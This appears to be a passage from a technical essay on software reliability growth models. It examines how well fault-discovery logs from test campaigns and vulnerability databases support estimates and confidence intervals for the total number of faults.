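With five discoveries, a decline in the discovery rate becomes clear only when the fitted fraction of faults found is at least 94 per cent. This threshold falls to 44 per cent with 100 discoveries and about 17 per cent with 1,000. A clear decline therefore doesn't show that testing is nearly finished. The estimated total is also still imprecise, with a standard error of around 40 per cent at the threshold in every row.

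Waiting for a clear decline also biases estimates from small logs downward. Suppose testers have found five faults out of eight, or about 63 per cent. By the normal approximation, they have a 15 per cent chance of seeing a clear decline. Whenever they do see one, the estimated total is at most 5.3, well below the true total of eight. With the same share of faults found, the chance of seeing a clear decline rises to 22 per cent with ten discoveries, 35 per cent with 20 and 65 per cent with 50.

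Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. A team that calculates U every week and fits the model the first time U drops below −1.645 has more than a 5% chance of mistaking a constant discovery rate for a falling one, because U could cross the threshold by chance in any week. The team can avoid this by fixing the test date in advance or setting a stricter threshold.

Real logs often show no decline in the discovery rate. Littlewood and Sofer mention that simple trend tests had found reliability growth in only a few of the seventeen programs whose data Musa published. For one program, System 40, they found significant growth over the whole log but no significant growth in either half. They suspected a sudden improvement midway, although Musa remembered nothing in the testing that would explain it. Fitting a curve that assumes a smooth decline to a sudden improvement gives no sound basis for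 extrapolation, however significant the test result.

### Rules of thumb

Practitioners mostly rely on simpler rules, such as ignoring the estimated total until about 60 per cent of the planned testing is done. Wood took this figure from Musa's 1987 textbook, a case study by Ehrlich and colleagues, and his own experience at Tandem. He meant it to describe when estimates had tended to settle, and thought it early enough because managers pay little attention to the model until testing is nearly over. *An Empirical Method for Selecting Software Reliability Growth Models* (Stringfellow and Andrews, 2002) describes a formal procedure for using the estimates. Each week, testers fit several models to the cumulative failures and use those that pass a set of checks to decide on release. According to *Selecting the Best Reliability Model to Predict Residual Defects* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetrò, 2015),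 that procedure applies only once 60 per cent of the planned tests are complete.

This rule is hard to rely on because it measures progress through a schedule rather than the share of faults found. Suppose the full plan would find 95 per cent of the faults. At 60 per cent of the effort, testers have found 83 per cent of them and need about 39 discoveries to reduce the error in the estimated total to 20 per cent. If the full plan would find only 63 per cent, they have found 45 per cent by the same point and need about 480 discoveries for the same accuracy. Testers can't tell which case applies without knowing b, the parameter that the early data leave uncertain.

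Another rule is based on how stable the estimates are. Wood suggested that a usable total should change by no more than 10 per cent from one week to the next, since no manager will believe a model that predicts 50 remaining faults one week and 200 the next. Ullah and colleagues adopted this threshold but acknowledged that it is subjective. They worked with open-source projects, and instead of waiting for 60 per cent of a test plan, they fitted each model to the first three quarters of the available data, then added the rest week by week to see whether the total stayed within 10 per cent. If several models passed, they chose the one with the highest total because they considered an overestimate safer than an underestimate. If none passed, they concluded that the data were insufficient.

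A 10 per cent rule catches the largest swings in the estimated total, but in a small log it mostly detects whether anyone has found a fault recently. In the ten-fault example, ten more hours without a discovery lower the total from 11.7 to 11.0, which passes. A discovery at hour 101 would instead raise it to 16.1, which fails. Testers need about 125 discoveries before one more will typically move a Goel–Okumoto total by less than 10 per cent, if those discoveries are 39 per cent of all the faults. They need about 60 if they have found 63 per cent, 30 at 86 per cent and 20 at 95 per cent.

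An estimate that drifts slowly can also pass a week-to-week stability check. For one Tandem release, Wood's estimate was 116 in week 12 of 20, 60 per cent of the way through the schedule. It rose to 139 over the next five weeks without changing by more than 10 per cent in any week. A drift of this size is unsurprising, since the error formula gives a standard error of 17 per cent in week 12, although the formula assumes a maximum-likelihood fit and Wood used least squares. Consecutive fits share nearly all their data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is close to the true total.

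The Jelinski–Moranda fits to Musa's System 3 are a worse case, because they repeatedly gave estimates of no remaining faults. From the 25th failure to the 38th, the estimated total rose by one with each failure, a change of 4 per cent or less. All these estimates satisfy the 10 per cent rule, and all but possibly the last were wrong. Ullah and colleagues would still have rejected these fits, because they discard any model whose predicted total does not exceed the number of faults already found.

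There is some evidence that such rules help with decisions. Stringfellow's *An integrated method for improving testing effectiveness and efficiency* (2000) reports that the method recommended the right release decisions, judging by post-release data and interviews with the test manager. Ullah and colleagues found that their version picked the best of eight models for 17 of 21 open-source releases and the second best for the other four. Neither result shows that the estimated totals were accurate, because an inaccurate estimate can still fall on the correct side of a release limit, and the best of eight models may still be poor.

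Forman and Singpurwalla advised in 1977 that testers trust the estimate only near the end of debugging. Testers would have to know that the end is near, and none of these rules can fully establish that. Littlewood and Sofer had a further reason to doubt the advice, because the worst estimates for System 3 came at the end of its log. If the program was almost free of faults by then, testers following the advice would have trusted the estimates when they were least reliable.

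It is circular to use the estimated fraction of faults found to decide whether the end is near, because that fraction comes from the same fit as the total. When the estimated total is too low, the estimated fraction is too high and the calculated standard error is too small. The testers in the earlier example have found five of the eight faults and happen to see a decline that just counts as clear. They estimate from the fit that they have found 94 per cent of the faults, and the error formula for N gives a standard error of 15 per cent. With the true fraction, 63 per cent, the formula gives 96 per cent.

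## What confidence intervals say when counts are small

At hour 100 of the five-fault example, the Jelinski–Moranda model gives an estimated total of 6 faults and the Goel–Okumoto model gives 23. A 95 per cent confidence interval should show how far such estimates could be from the truth. It is a range calculated from the log using a fixed rule. Over many repetitions of the test, the ranges produced by this rule must contain the true total at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that total is. This does not mean that any particular range has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true total.

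A confidence interval does not need an upper limit. "At least five faults" is a valid one, and for a short log this is often the only kind the data support.

### Two standard errors either side

The usual confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At hour 100, the large-sample formula gives the Jelinski–Moranda estimate of six faults a standard error of 3.3, so the interval runs from −0.5 to 12.5. The lower end is impossible because testers have already found five faults. The upper end excludes a total of 13, although the likelihood of 13 faults is still 0.80 times that of six. For Goel–Okumoto, the same method gives an interval from about −240 to 286.

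Van Pul (1993), in *Statistical Analysis of Software Reliability Models*, measured how often such intervals fail. He simulated 10,000 logs from the Jelinski–Moranda model for programs of three sizes, stopping each test when about 63 per cent of the faults had been found. The table compares the usual method with likelihood intervals, which the next part explains.

| True total | Two standard errors: share containing the truth | Average interval | Likelihood interval: share containing the truth | Average interval |
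|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 7 to 88 | 94% | 33 to ∞ |
| 500 | 91% | 376 to 636 | 95% | 415 to 780 |
| 5,000 | 95% | 4,629 to 5,386 | 95% | 4,672 to 5,441 |

With 50 faults, the usual confidence interval missed the true value in 22 per cent of runs instead of the intended 5, almost always because its upper end was too low. These figures exclude 973 runs that had no finite estimate.

When symmetric confidence intervals miss the true total, they fall below it because the likelihood is skewed. The likelihood is zero below the number of faults already found but declines very slowly above its peak, so an interval that extends equally far on both sides of the estimate cannot match its shape. An estimate that is too low also has too small a standard error, which makes the interval short when its upper end must be far above the estimate to include the true total.

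### Likelihood intervals

A likelihood interval contains every total whose likelihood is at least a stated fraction of the maximum. For 95 per cent confidence the fraction is 0.147, which corresponds to a drop of 1.92 in the log-likelihood. This value comes from large-sample theory, but unlike an interval from the usual method, a likelihood interval follows the shape of the likelihood.

For the Jelinski–Moranda model at hour 100, with the best value of b at each total, the relative likelihoods are as follows:

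| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood relative to the maximum | 0.95 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The relative likelihood stays well above the cutoff of 0.147 for every total from 5 upwards, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to infinity. Even a 50 per cent interval runs from 5 to 13. The interval has a finite upper limit only at confidence levels below about 66 per cent.

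The Goel–Okumoto likelihood is even flatter. Its best fit improves on a constant discovery rate by only 0.012 in log-likelihood, and an improvement of 1.92 would be needed to exclude a constant rate. The interval for a runs from about 2.5 to infinity. It can start below five because a is the expected total number of faults, and a process that yields 2.5 faults on average will sometimes yield five.

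These intervals are much steadier than the estimates. Across the five fits between hour 88 and hour 140, the Jelinski–Moranda estimate varies between 5 and 10 faults, while the 95 per cent interval has no upper limit in any of them. At hour 120 the estimate implies that no faults remain, but the likelihood of an unlimited number of faults is still 0.27 times the maximum. The fault discovered at hour 121 contradicts the estimate but is consistent with the interval.

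Without that sixth discovery, the Jelinski–Moranda interval would have had no upper limit until about hour 136. The Goel–Okumoto interval would have had none until about hour 187, when the best estimate would have been 5.2.

The Jelinski–Moranda interval closes earlier, but sometimes wrongly. If five discoveries come from a practically endless supply, the 95 per cent likelihood interval excludes an endless supply about 13 per cent of the time. The factor of 0.147 is therefore too strict for this model when counts are this small, and van Pul's figure of 94 per cent, which comes from logs with about 32 discoveries, does not apply to logs with five.

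Joe and Reid studied likelihood intervals for this problem and used the harmonic mean of an interval's two ends as a point estimate of the total number of faults. This estimate stays finite even when the upper end is infinite. If the interval runs from the number of faults found to infinity, the estimate is twice the number found, so five discoveries give an estimate of 10. The method avoids absurd estimates of zero remaining faults, but for such an interval the estimate does not depend on when the faults were discovered.

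### Limits from a test of each total

Spreij used the exact distribution of the data instead of the large-sample approximation. The method applies to fits made at the nth discovery and gives only an upper limit. It tests each possible N using the weighted average of the gaps used in the Littlewood–Verrall condition, and rejects N if that average is too large for a program with N faults. The upper limit is the largest N that is not rejected.

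Sometimes every N survives. If the supply of faults is endless, the weighted average behaves like the sum of n − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, which has mean (n − 1)/2 and standard deviation √((n − 1)/12). A finite 95 per cent limit therefore exists only if, approximately,

(0·g1 + 1·g2 + … + (n − 1)·gn)/(g1 + … + gn) > (n − 1)/2 + 1.645·√((n − 1)/12).

In terms of discovery times, this is the Laplace trend test with the last discovery left out. Spreij's method gives a finite 95 per cent upper limit on the total exactly when the log shows a decline in the discovery rate that is significant at the 5 per cent level. Until then, a tester who reports a finite 95 per cent upper limit must be relying on information or assumptions from outside the log.

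Spreij also warned that close to this boundary the upper limit depends strongly on the chosen confidence level. In the example, the upper limit at the sixth discovery (hour 121) is 17 at 70 per cent confidence, 39 at 75 per cent and more than 400 at 78 per cent, and there is no upper limit at 79 per cent.

The log from the Dutch aerospace laboratory shows how the limits behave on real data. A dash marks an infinite or very large value.

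| Discoveries | Estimate | 70% upper limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 123 | – | – |
| 14 | 16 | 18 | 60 |
| 20 | 111 | – | – |
| 30 | 39 | 46 | 113 |
| 34 | 38 | 41 | 54 |
| 40 | 47 | 50 | 69 |

Van Pul (1992), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Class of Statistical Models in Software Reliability*, prints a slightly longer version of the same log, in which the count reaches 43. The 70 per cent limits after 14 and 34 discoveries were therefore too low. Limits at that level should fail up to 30 per cent of the time, so these misses are not alarming, but a manager told "at most 18 faults" after the 14th discovery would have been badly misled. The later discoveries contradicted none of the finite 95 per cent limits in the table.

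Finkelstein and colleagues constructed two-sided intervals for tests that stop at a fixed T. Their method has three steps:

1. Find a range of plausible values for b. The larger b is, the earlier the discoveries tend to come, so the sum of the discovery times rules out values that are too high or too low.
2. Convert each end of that range into the chance, 1 − e^(−bT), that testing reveals a given fault by T.
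3. Keep the totals for which the observed number of discoveries would be unsurprising. The highest plausible chance of discovery gives the lower limit on N, and the lowest gives the upper limit.

The calculation uses four one-sided limits, any of which can be wrong, so for 95 per cent confidence each may fail only 1.25 per cent of the time. The resulting intervals are conservative, meaning that they contain the true total at least as often as the stated confidence level for every N and b, even when the log is small, but this makes them wider. This coverage is not strictly guaranteed in practice, because the exact distribution of the summed times proved numerically unstable and Finkelstein and colleagues replaced it with an approximation.

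Their upper limit is infinite whenever the data cannot rule out a b close to zero, meaning a nearly constant discovery rate. To rule this out with an error probability of only 1.25 per cent, the Laplace statistic must be below about −2.24. The upper limit can therefore be infinite even when the log shows a decline that is significant at the 5 per cent level.

### Averaging over the discovery rate per fault

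Osborne and Severini developed a different approach, based on the integrated likelihood. For each N, an ordinary likelihood interval uses only the value of b that fits the data best. The integrated likelihood instead averages over all values of b, and it always peaks at a finite N.

The simplest version, which gives every value of b equal weight, shows why. A huge number of faults is consistent with five discoveries in 100 hours only if b lies in a narrow range of tiny values. This range narrows as N grows, so the average likelihood falls towards zero. At hour 100 of the example, totals from 5 to 15 have an average likelihood at least 0.147 times the maximum, and the interval now has an upper end.

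This upper end must come from the weights, because the log has not changed. If the average instead gives equal weight to equal *ratios* of b, so that the range from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as the range from 0.01 to 0.1, the result is proportional to the ordinary likelihood. An unlimited supply then scores 0.63 again, and the interval has no upper limit. An analyst may have good reasons for preferring one weighting, but with five discoveries the upper end is either 15 or infinity, depending on that choice.

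### Musa's data

Finkelstein and colleagues compared their conservative intervals with Osborne and Severini's on 16 of Musa's data sets. The table shows ten of these data sets, ordered by mean discovery time as a share of T. All are 95 per cent intervals under the Jelinski–Moranda model.

| Data set | Discoveries | Mean discovery time / T | Estimate | Integrated likelihood | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
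| 4 | 53 | 0.14 | 53 | 53 to 53 | 53 to 56 |
| 3 | 38 | 0.20 | 38 | 38 to 40 | 38 to 45 |
| 40 | 101 | 0.22 | 102 | 101 to 105 | 101 to 111 |
| 6 | 73 | 0.35 | 85 | 76 to 114 | 73 to 148 |
| 14C | 36 | 0.40 | 47 | 38 to 122 | 36 to ∞ |
| 5 | 831 | 0.45 | 1,758 | 1,409 to 2,451 | 1,327 to 2,929 |
| SS4 | 196 | 0.45 | 435 | 290 to 1,065 | 264 to 26,515 |
| SS1A | 112 | 0.46 | 265 | 156 to 961 | 140 to ∞ |
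| SS1B | 375 | 0.49 | 2,535 | 860 to 11,189 | 814 to ∞ |
| SS2 | 192 | 0.51 | none | 441 to 13,279 | 450 to ∞ |

When discoveries have nearly stopped, both methods give tight intervals, even from a few dozen faults. With 53 discoveries at an average time of 0.14T, the conservative interval allows for at most three more. With 36 discoveries at an average time of 0.40T, the estimate of 47 looks reasonable, but the conservative interval has no upper end. The Laplace statistic for that log is −2.08, which would count as a clear decline but falls short of the −2.24 needed for a finite upper end. Data set SS4 just passes that threshold, at −2.28, but its upper end is 26,515, about 60 times the estimate, which is no more useful to a manager than having no upper end.

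An interval with no upper limit can still be informative. In data set SS2, testers had found 192 faults with no sign of a slowdown, and the lower limit is 450. If the model holds, they had found less than half of the faults, which is a strong reason to keep testing. The lower limit is rarely this useful when the log is short. In the five-fault example, it is five, the number of faults already found.

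The tight intervals may also be misleading, because they allow for chance but not for errors in the model, including its assumption that all faults are equally easy to find. Data set 40 comes from the program in which Littlewood and Sofer suspected a sudden improvement midway. If anything other than a drop in the number of remaining faults caused that improvement, the narrow interval from 101 to 111 is meaningless.

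### Why some rules never return infinity

Integrated likelihood gives a finite upper end for all 16 data sets, including the one with no finite estimate. However, a rule that always returns a finite upper end cannot guarantee that its intervals contain the true number of faults as often as the stated confidence level requires.

Suppose that three programs contain ten thousand, a million and a billion faults, and that testers initially discover faults at the same rate in each. In a test that reveals five faults, the rate barely drops in any of them, so each program is about equally likely to produce any given log. The rule therefore gives practically the same distribution of upper limits for all three. Since these limits are all finite, a program with enough faults will have a total above nearly all of them, and the interval will almost never contain that total.

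A valid rule for 95 per cent confidence intervals must therefore give an infinite upper end in at least 95 per cent of tests in which the discovery rate is truly constant. The only way to avoid this is to assume a maximum total in advance, for example from the size of the program. That can be sensible, but the upper end then depends on the assumption at least as much as on the log.

The parametric bootstrap has the same problem. The analyst fits the model, simulates many new logs from the fitted values, re-estimates the total from each, and uses the spread of the results to gauge the error, without having to derive any distributions. But the simulated programs have the estimated number of faults rather than the true number, and this matters most when the estimate lies at a boundary.

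At hour 120 of the example, the Jelinski–Moranda estimate is five, so every simulated program contains exactly five faults. More than nine in ten of the simulated logs then yield an estimate of five or fewer. If the tester uses the 90th percentile of these estimates as a 90 per cent upper limit, the limit is also five, so it repeats the error in the original estimate while appearing precise.

At the other boundary the estimate is not finite, so the analyst has no finite program to simulate. Even when the estimate is finite, some simulated logs can fail to give a finite total, and discarding them cuts off the upper tail that the interval is supposed to describe.

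Van Pul proved that the bootstrap works as the number of faults grows very large, then tried it on programs with 50 faults. The plain bootstrap's nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 68 per cent of cases. A studentised version, which divides each simulated error by its own standard error, reached 81 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for likelihood intervals on the same data. The studentised version's one-sided upper limits held in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 89 per cent for the likelihood method.

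Van Pul saw it as an advantage that bootstrap upper limits are always finite and called infinite ones "in some sense less informative", but also acknowledged that testers may need to know when the data cannot exclude a constant failure rate. For a release decision, knowing this seems more important than having a finite limit. These conditions were also fairly favourable, with some 32 discoveries and almost two thirds of the faults found. With five discoveries and a nearly constant rate, a limit that is always finite could be much less reliable.

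### What longer testing cannot settle

With enough testing, the Jelinski–Moranda interval shrinks to a single value and the estimate reaches the true N. Finkelstein and colleagues proved that the estimate does so at the latest once T exceeds the sum of all the discovery times. If the example system had only five faults, the 95 per cent likelihood interval would shrink to the single value five at about hour 265. The estimate of b, however, never becomes exact. It settles at N divided by the sum of the discovery times, here 0.021 per hour, and further testing does not improve it.

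In the Goel–Okumoto model, a has the same problem as b. It is the expected total number of faults, and testing one program forever gives only one count from which to estimate it. If the final count is five, the 95 per cent likelihood interval for a narrows to between 1.8 and 10.7, and more testing does not narrow it further.

Jeske and Pham proved in *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* that the maximum-likelihood estimates do not converge as testing continues. They pointed out that this matters in practice because extending the test is the most natural way to make software more reliable before release. An analyst might expect a longer test to make the estimates exact as well. *On Maximum Likelihood Estimation for a General Non-homogeneous Poisson Process* covers a wider class of Poisson models in which the expected number of failures is bounded.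 For these models, the estimates need not converge and their errors need not become normally distributed, which removes the usual justification for adding and subtracting two standard errors.

A better estimator would not help. Nayak, Bose and Kundu (2008), in *On inconsistency of estimators of parameters of non-homogeneous Poisson process models*, proved that no method can estimate the parameters consistently in any Poisson model with a finite expected total. Such a model generates only finitely many failures, even in unlimited time, so some uncertainty remains however long testing continues.

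Van Pul, and Geurts and colleagues, therefore kept the testing time T fixed and let the number of faults grow. Estimates become accurate as that number grows, but a tester with a small program cannot reach this accuracy by testing longer.

Uncertainty about a matters little for the program being tested, because the expected number of remaining faults, a·e^(−bT), goes to zero with enough testing whatever a is. The value of a does matter for predicting the number of faults in another program from the same process, but data from a single program can never determine a.

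## What happened when real test campaigns were re-fitted

An analyst can test a growth model on a finished log by cutting the log off after, say, the tenth failure, fitting the model to the part before the cut, and comparing the estimated total with the failures that followed. Repeating this at later cuts shows how the estimate changes as data accumulate.

Re-fitting reveals estimates that are too low much more readily than estimates that are too high. Finding a 17th fault proves an estimate of 16 wrong, but an estimate of 123 could still be right after any test that ends with fewer than 123 discoveries.

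### The Dutch log and Musa's systems

Spreij's Jelinski–Moranda estimates for the Dutch aerospace log fell from 123 at the 10th failure to 16 at the 14th, then rose to 111 by the 20th. Individual gaps between failures explain most of these swings. The 14th failure came 24,270 seconds of execution after the 13th, the longest gap up to then, and a long gap at the end of a log lowers the estimate. The next six gaps included short ones of 40, 980 and 1,120 seconds, which raised the estimate back above 100.

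The estimates became steadier later. Six fits between the 30th and the 40th failure gave totals from 38 to 47, and by then the average gap between failures was at least four times as long as over the first ten. But four of those six estimates were still too low, since the longer version of the log records 43 failures.

Littlewood and Sofer published the estimate as it stood after each failure in two of Musa's logs. Eight consecutive failures from System 3 show how easily the estimate changes.

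| Failure | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th | 11th | 12th | 13th | 14th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before it, in seconds | 1,077 | 15 | 15 | 92 | 50 | 71 | 606 | 1,189 |
| Estimated total | 7 | 8 | 12 | 19 | 55 | none | 22 | 15 |

Five short gaps between failures, about four minutes in total, changed the estimate from no remaining faults to no finite total. Two longer gaps then brought it back to 15. Every fit from the 25th failure to the 38th again implied that no faults remained.

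System 40 went through the same cycle more slowly. After the 8th, 9th and 10th failures, the estimate equalled the number already found. It reached 57 at the 15th failure and had no finite value at the 16th. Most fits from there to the 53rd failure gave no finite total, and the few finite ones ranged from 132 to 9,496. The 54th failure came after an unusually long gap, and the estimate dropped to 78. It stayed between 73 and 104 until the 75th failure. A gap of 2.1 million seconds, about 24 days of execution, followed. From the 76th failure to the 99th, every estimate equalled the number already found, so no faults should have remained, but failures continued until the log ended at 101.

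In System 5, none of the fits made over the first 150 failures gave a finite total. The fit to the complete log of 831 failures gives a total of 1,758 faults. If that is about right, the first 150 were less than 9 per cent of the faults. Under a Goel–Okumoto model, a single fit at that stage would lack a finite total nearly 40 per cent of the time. Consecutive fits share almost all their data, so a long run of fits without a finite total is less surprising than it seems.

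Littlewood and Sofer also scored the model without needing the true total number of faults. Before each failure, they used the earlier data to predict the length of the next gap, and noted the percentile of the predicted distribution at which the real gap fell. A good model produces percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. When the model estimates that no faults remain, it predicts an endless gap, so any real gap falls at the zero percentile. This happened in thirteen of the last twenty predictions for System 3.

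Their Bayesian version of the model did better on System 3, where its probability that no faults remained varied between 20 and 62 per cent over the same stretch. On System 40, however, it gave a 94 per cent probability after the 80th failure that the program was free of faults, and 21 more failures followed. A prior distribution can make an estimate from little data less extreme, but it helps little when the model's assumptions don't fit the program.

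The results were better for some logs. For System 1, predictions of the time to the next failure were reasonably good between the 34th and 90th failures, but then became much too optimistic. Littlewood and Sofer suspected that the testing or the program had changed, but Musa, who had collected the data, knew of no such change.

### Four releases at Tandem

The strongest evidence for growth models comes from Wood, who fitted the Goel–Okumoto curve to four releases of Tandem software week by week and then waited a year to see what customers found. The table gives his estimated totals. The last row is the number of faults found in testing plus those found in the first year of use.

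| Week of testing | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | | | 163 | |
| 9 | | | 107 | |
| 10 | 98 | 203 | 93 | 84 |
| 11 | 107 | 192 | 87 | 53 |
| 12 | 116 | 179 | 84 | 44 |
| 13 | 123 | 178 | | 45 |
| 14 | 129 | 184 | | 46 |
| 15 | 129 | 184 | | 48 |
| 16 | 134 | 183 | | 48 |
| 17 | 139 | 182 | | 50 |
| 18 | 138 | 183 | | 51 |
| 19 | 135 | 184 | | 52 |
| 20 | 133 | | | |
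| Found in testing | 100 | 120 | 61 | 42 |
| Known after a year | 134 | 128 | 81 | 51 |

Three of the four final estimates were close. At the end of testing, the model predicted 33 remaining faults in Release 1, 23 in Release 3 and 10 in Release 4, and 34, 20 and 9 appeared in the first year. For Release 2 it predicted 64, and only 8 appeared.

The estimates became usable at about the point when weekly discoveries had clearly begun to decline. In week 7 of Release 3, the mean discovery time was 0.51 of the testing so far, so a maximum-likelihood fit would have given no finite total. Wood's least-squares fits that week gave 5,000 or 400, depending on the units. In week 8 the Laplace statistic U was about −1.2, not yet a clear decline, and the estimate was 163, twice the number of faults known a year after release. In week 9 U was −2.3 and the estimate was 107. Release 4 followed the same pattern.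 Between weeks 10 and 11, U went from −1.0 to −1.9 and the estimate fell from 84 to 53.

Once the decline was clear, every estimate for Releases 1, 3 and 4 was within about a third of the final count. The values of U are approximate because Wood disguised Tandem's data by rescaling all fault counts so that Release 1 had 100. If the real counts were twice as large, each U would be about 1.4 times as far from zero.

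Release 2 also had a clear decline, with U at −3.0 by the end, so the trend test would not have predicted that miss. Wood's explanation is that Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used. Release 3 was largely the same program with some additions, and testing of the two overlapped. With so few people using Release 2, many of its faults could have gone unnoticed, so the 8 that turned up are weak evidence of the total.

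Wood therefore treated Releases 2 and 3 as one program that had received new code partway through testing, after about 9,700 hours. The method, which he took from Musa's textbook, has three steps:

1. Fit one Goel–Okumoto curve to the discoveries before the new code arrived, and another to those after it, with effort and discoveries counted from zero again.
2. Use the two curves to move the discoveries to the times at which they would have come if the new code had been there from the start.
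3. Fit a single curve to the adjusted log.

This gave an estimated total of 214 faults. Testing had already found 181, so the prediction was 33 more, and 28 were found in the first year. Wood's headline result therefore compares predictions of 33, 33 and 10 faults with the 34, 28 and 9 found.

Wood cautioned that he had changed the data or the method for each release, and that no single procedure seemed able to handle them all. For Release 4, he added test hours from groups that were not testing the product directly but were reporting many of its faults. He defended the changes by arguing that the differences between releases were evident during testing, not only in hindsight. But he also wrote that he examined Release 2 in detail because its prediction had been much too high, which he could only have known later.

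Other choices, such as the model and the measure of testing time, mattered at least as much. For Release 1, where the known total is 134, the Goel–Okumoto estimate in the last week was 133. On the same data, three S-shaped models (in which discoveries speed up before they slow down) gave between 102 and 112, and two other models in which discoveries slow down from the start gave 213 and 462. Giving half weight to the hours spent rerunning old tests raised the Goel–Okumoto estimate from 133 to 159. For Release 4, fitting with calendar time gave no estimate until week 15, and then gave totals of 457, 178, 125, 101 and 85 in successive weeks.

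The fitting method also changed the estimates. Maximum likelihood would have predicted 22, 17 and 20 remaining faults in Releases 1, 3 and 4, while the field counts for the first year were 34, 20 and 9. Wood preferred least squares partly because its results were slightly closer to the field counts, so the agreement between his predictions and those counts is partly a result of selection. A fairer test would have been to choose the model, the measure of effort and the fitting method using these four releases, then apply them unchanged to a fifth.

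Chance also helped. At the end of testing for Release 4, the 90 per cent maximum-likelihood interval for the total was 51 to 106 faults, or 9 to 64 remaining. The count a year later was at the bottom of that range. Wood noted that such intervals were often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining faults.

Still, these are real successes, and an organisation that tests similar releases in a similar way could reasonably hope to repeat them. It is hard to know how often others did so. Littlewood and Sofer suspected that unsuccessful attempts went unpublished because journals preferred positive results, and complained that companies guard their failure data because they fear losing their customers' confidence.

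### Good fits and short forecasts

Later studies had far more data, mostly from open-source projects, but often tested something easier than estimating the total number of faults. The largest is *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, which covers 88 projects with about 384,000 reported faults. It fits nine models to each project's whole history and to 29 separate releases, for a total of 1,053 fits. It leaves out releases with fewer than 20 faults because the models' parameters could not be estimated.

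The models fit the data closely, but a close fit cannot show that a finite total exists, let alone that the estimate of it is right. Average R², the share of the variation in the cumulative counts that the curve accounts for, is between 0.90 and 0.98 for all nine models. Because a cumulative count can only rise, almost any rising curve will follow it closely. Duane's model, in which discoveries continue without limit, averages 0.963, higher than the Goel–Okumoto model's 0.935.

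The study acknowledges that a model can fit well but predict badly, and leaves prediction to future work. It cites Rahmani and colleagues, who found that the Weibull model had the best fit on five open-source projects but the worst predictions.

Huynh's audit of growth models includes forecasts for three published industrial logs. The IBM log covers 21 days and 46 failures. Huynh fitted a model with a logistic discovery rate to the first 14 days, which contained 30 failures, and estimated a total of 99.3 failures. The same fit forecast 19.1 failures for the remaining seven days, and 16 occurred.

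That forecast is reasonably good, since a count with an expected value of 19.1 varies by more than four either way through chance alone. But its accuracy is almost no evidence for the total of 99. The first 14 days averaged 2.14 failures a day, and continuing at that rate predicts 15 for the next seven, which is even closer. Over seven days, a program with 69 faults left produces nearly the same number of failures as one with an unlimited number.

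The estimate of 99 also depends entirely on the fitted curve's slowdown after day 14, where the data end. Huynh warns that getting a number from the Goel–Okumoto fit to the same 14 days does not mean a finite estimate exists.

The other two logs are longer. One contains 461 failures over 81 weeks from TROPICO, a telephone switching system, and the other contains 203 over 51 weeks from a wireless product. Huynh checked how far the forecasts for all three logs depended on technical settings. Widening the range in which the software searched for parameter values changed the forecast by more than 5 per cent in 6 of 36 comparisons. Setting two of the parameters equal, as the original definition of some of the models requires, changed it by that much in 17 of 18. These results are worrying because a forecast of the next few weeks is usually much steadier than an estimate of the total.

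### Security vulnerabilities

Public databases record when people report security vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. These records cover many years of searching the same program, much longer than an ordinary test campaign, but researchers still disagreed about whether discoveries were slowing down.

In 2005 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used growth models to ask whether the hunt for vulnerabilities does any good. The argument turns on the total. When a well-meaning researcher finds a vulnerability and publishes it, attackers learn of it and break into machines that nobody has repaired yet. Publication prevents harm only if attackers would otherwise have found the same hole themselves. Let p be the chance of such a rediscovery, C1 the cost of attacks before the hole becomes public and C2 the cost of attacks afterwards. By Rescorla's argument,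 publishing pays only if

p(C1 + C2) > C2.

The chance p is at most the share of all vulnerabilities that anyone will find during the program's life. If a program has a vast number of vulnerabilities, two people will rarely find the same one, and p is tiny. Rescorla chose the Goel–Okumoto model because it is the simplest that implies a finite number, and noted that the projected total is effectively infinite unless the discovery rate falls.

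Rescorla could not exclude a constant discovery rate over long periods, and found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Reports for Red Hat 6.2 did decline, but there were other possible reasons. However, failing to find a decline is weak evidence that there is none. When 50 discoveries make up 39 per cent of all faults, the Laplace test misses the decline about three times in four.

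A year later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They started with the version released in May 1998 and traced every vulnerability reported over the next seven and a half years to the code that had introduced it. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already present in that first version. The models require that faults from new code be excluded, so the analysis counted only these 87. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports declined, but the decline was slow, and the median vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years.

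Their half-yearly counts make it possible to see what a Goel–Okumoto fit would have given along the way.

| Years since release | Vulnerabilities found | Laplace statistic U | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 55 | 0.3 | none |
| 4 | 58 | −0.7 | 217 |
| 4.5 | 66 | −0.4 | 397 |
| 5 | 72 | −0.6 | 325 |
| 5.5 | 74 | −1.5 | 162 |
| 6 | 76 | −2.2 | 129 |
| 6.5 | 83 | −1.8 | 164 |
| 7 | 86 | −2.3 | 149 |
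| 7.5 | 87 | −3.0 | 128 |

There is no sign of a slowdown for the first three and a half years. Estimates made over the next year and a half differ by almost a factor of two, and the decline is clear only after six years. From then on the estimates stay between 128 and 164. An analyst who studied the program after four years could easily have reached the opposite conclusion from one who studied it after seven.

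Something similar happened with *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier analysis of OpenBSD by Ozment that used a smaller data set. Ozment later reported in an added note that, with more data, the decline started later and was slower than the paper had predicted.

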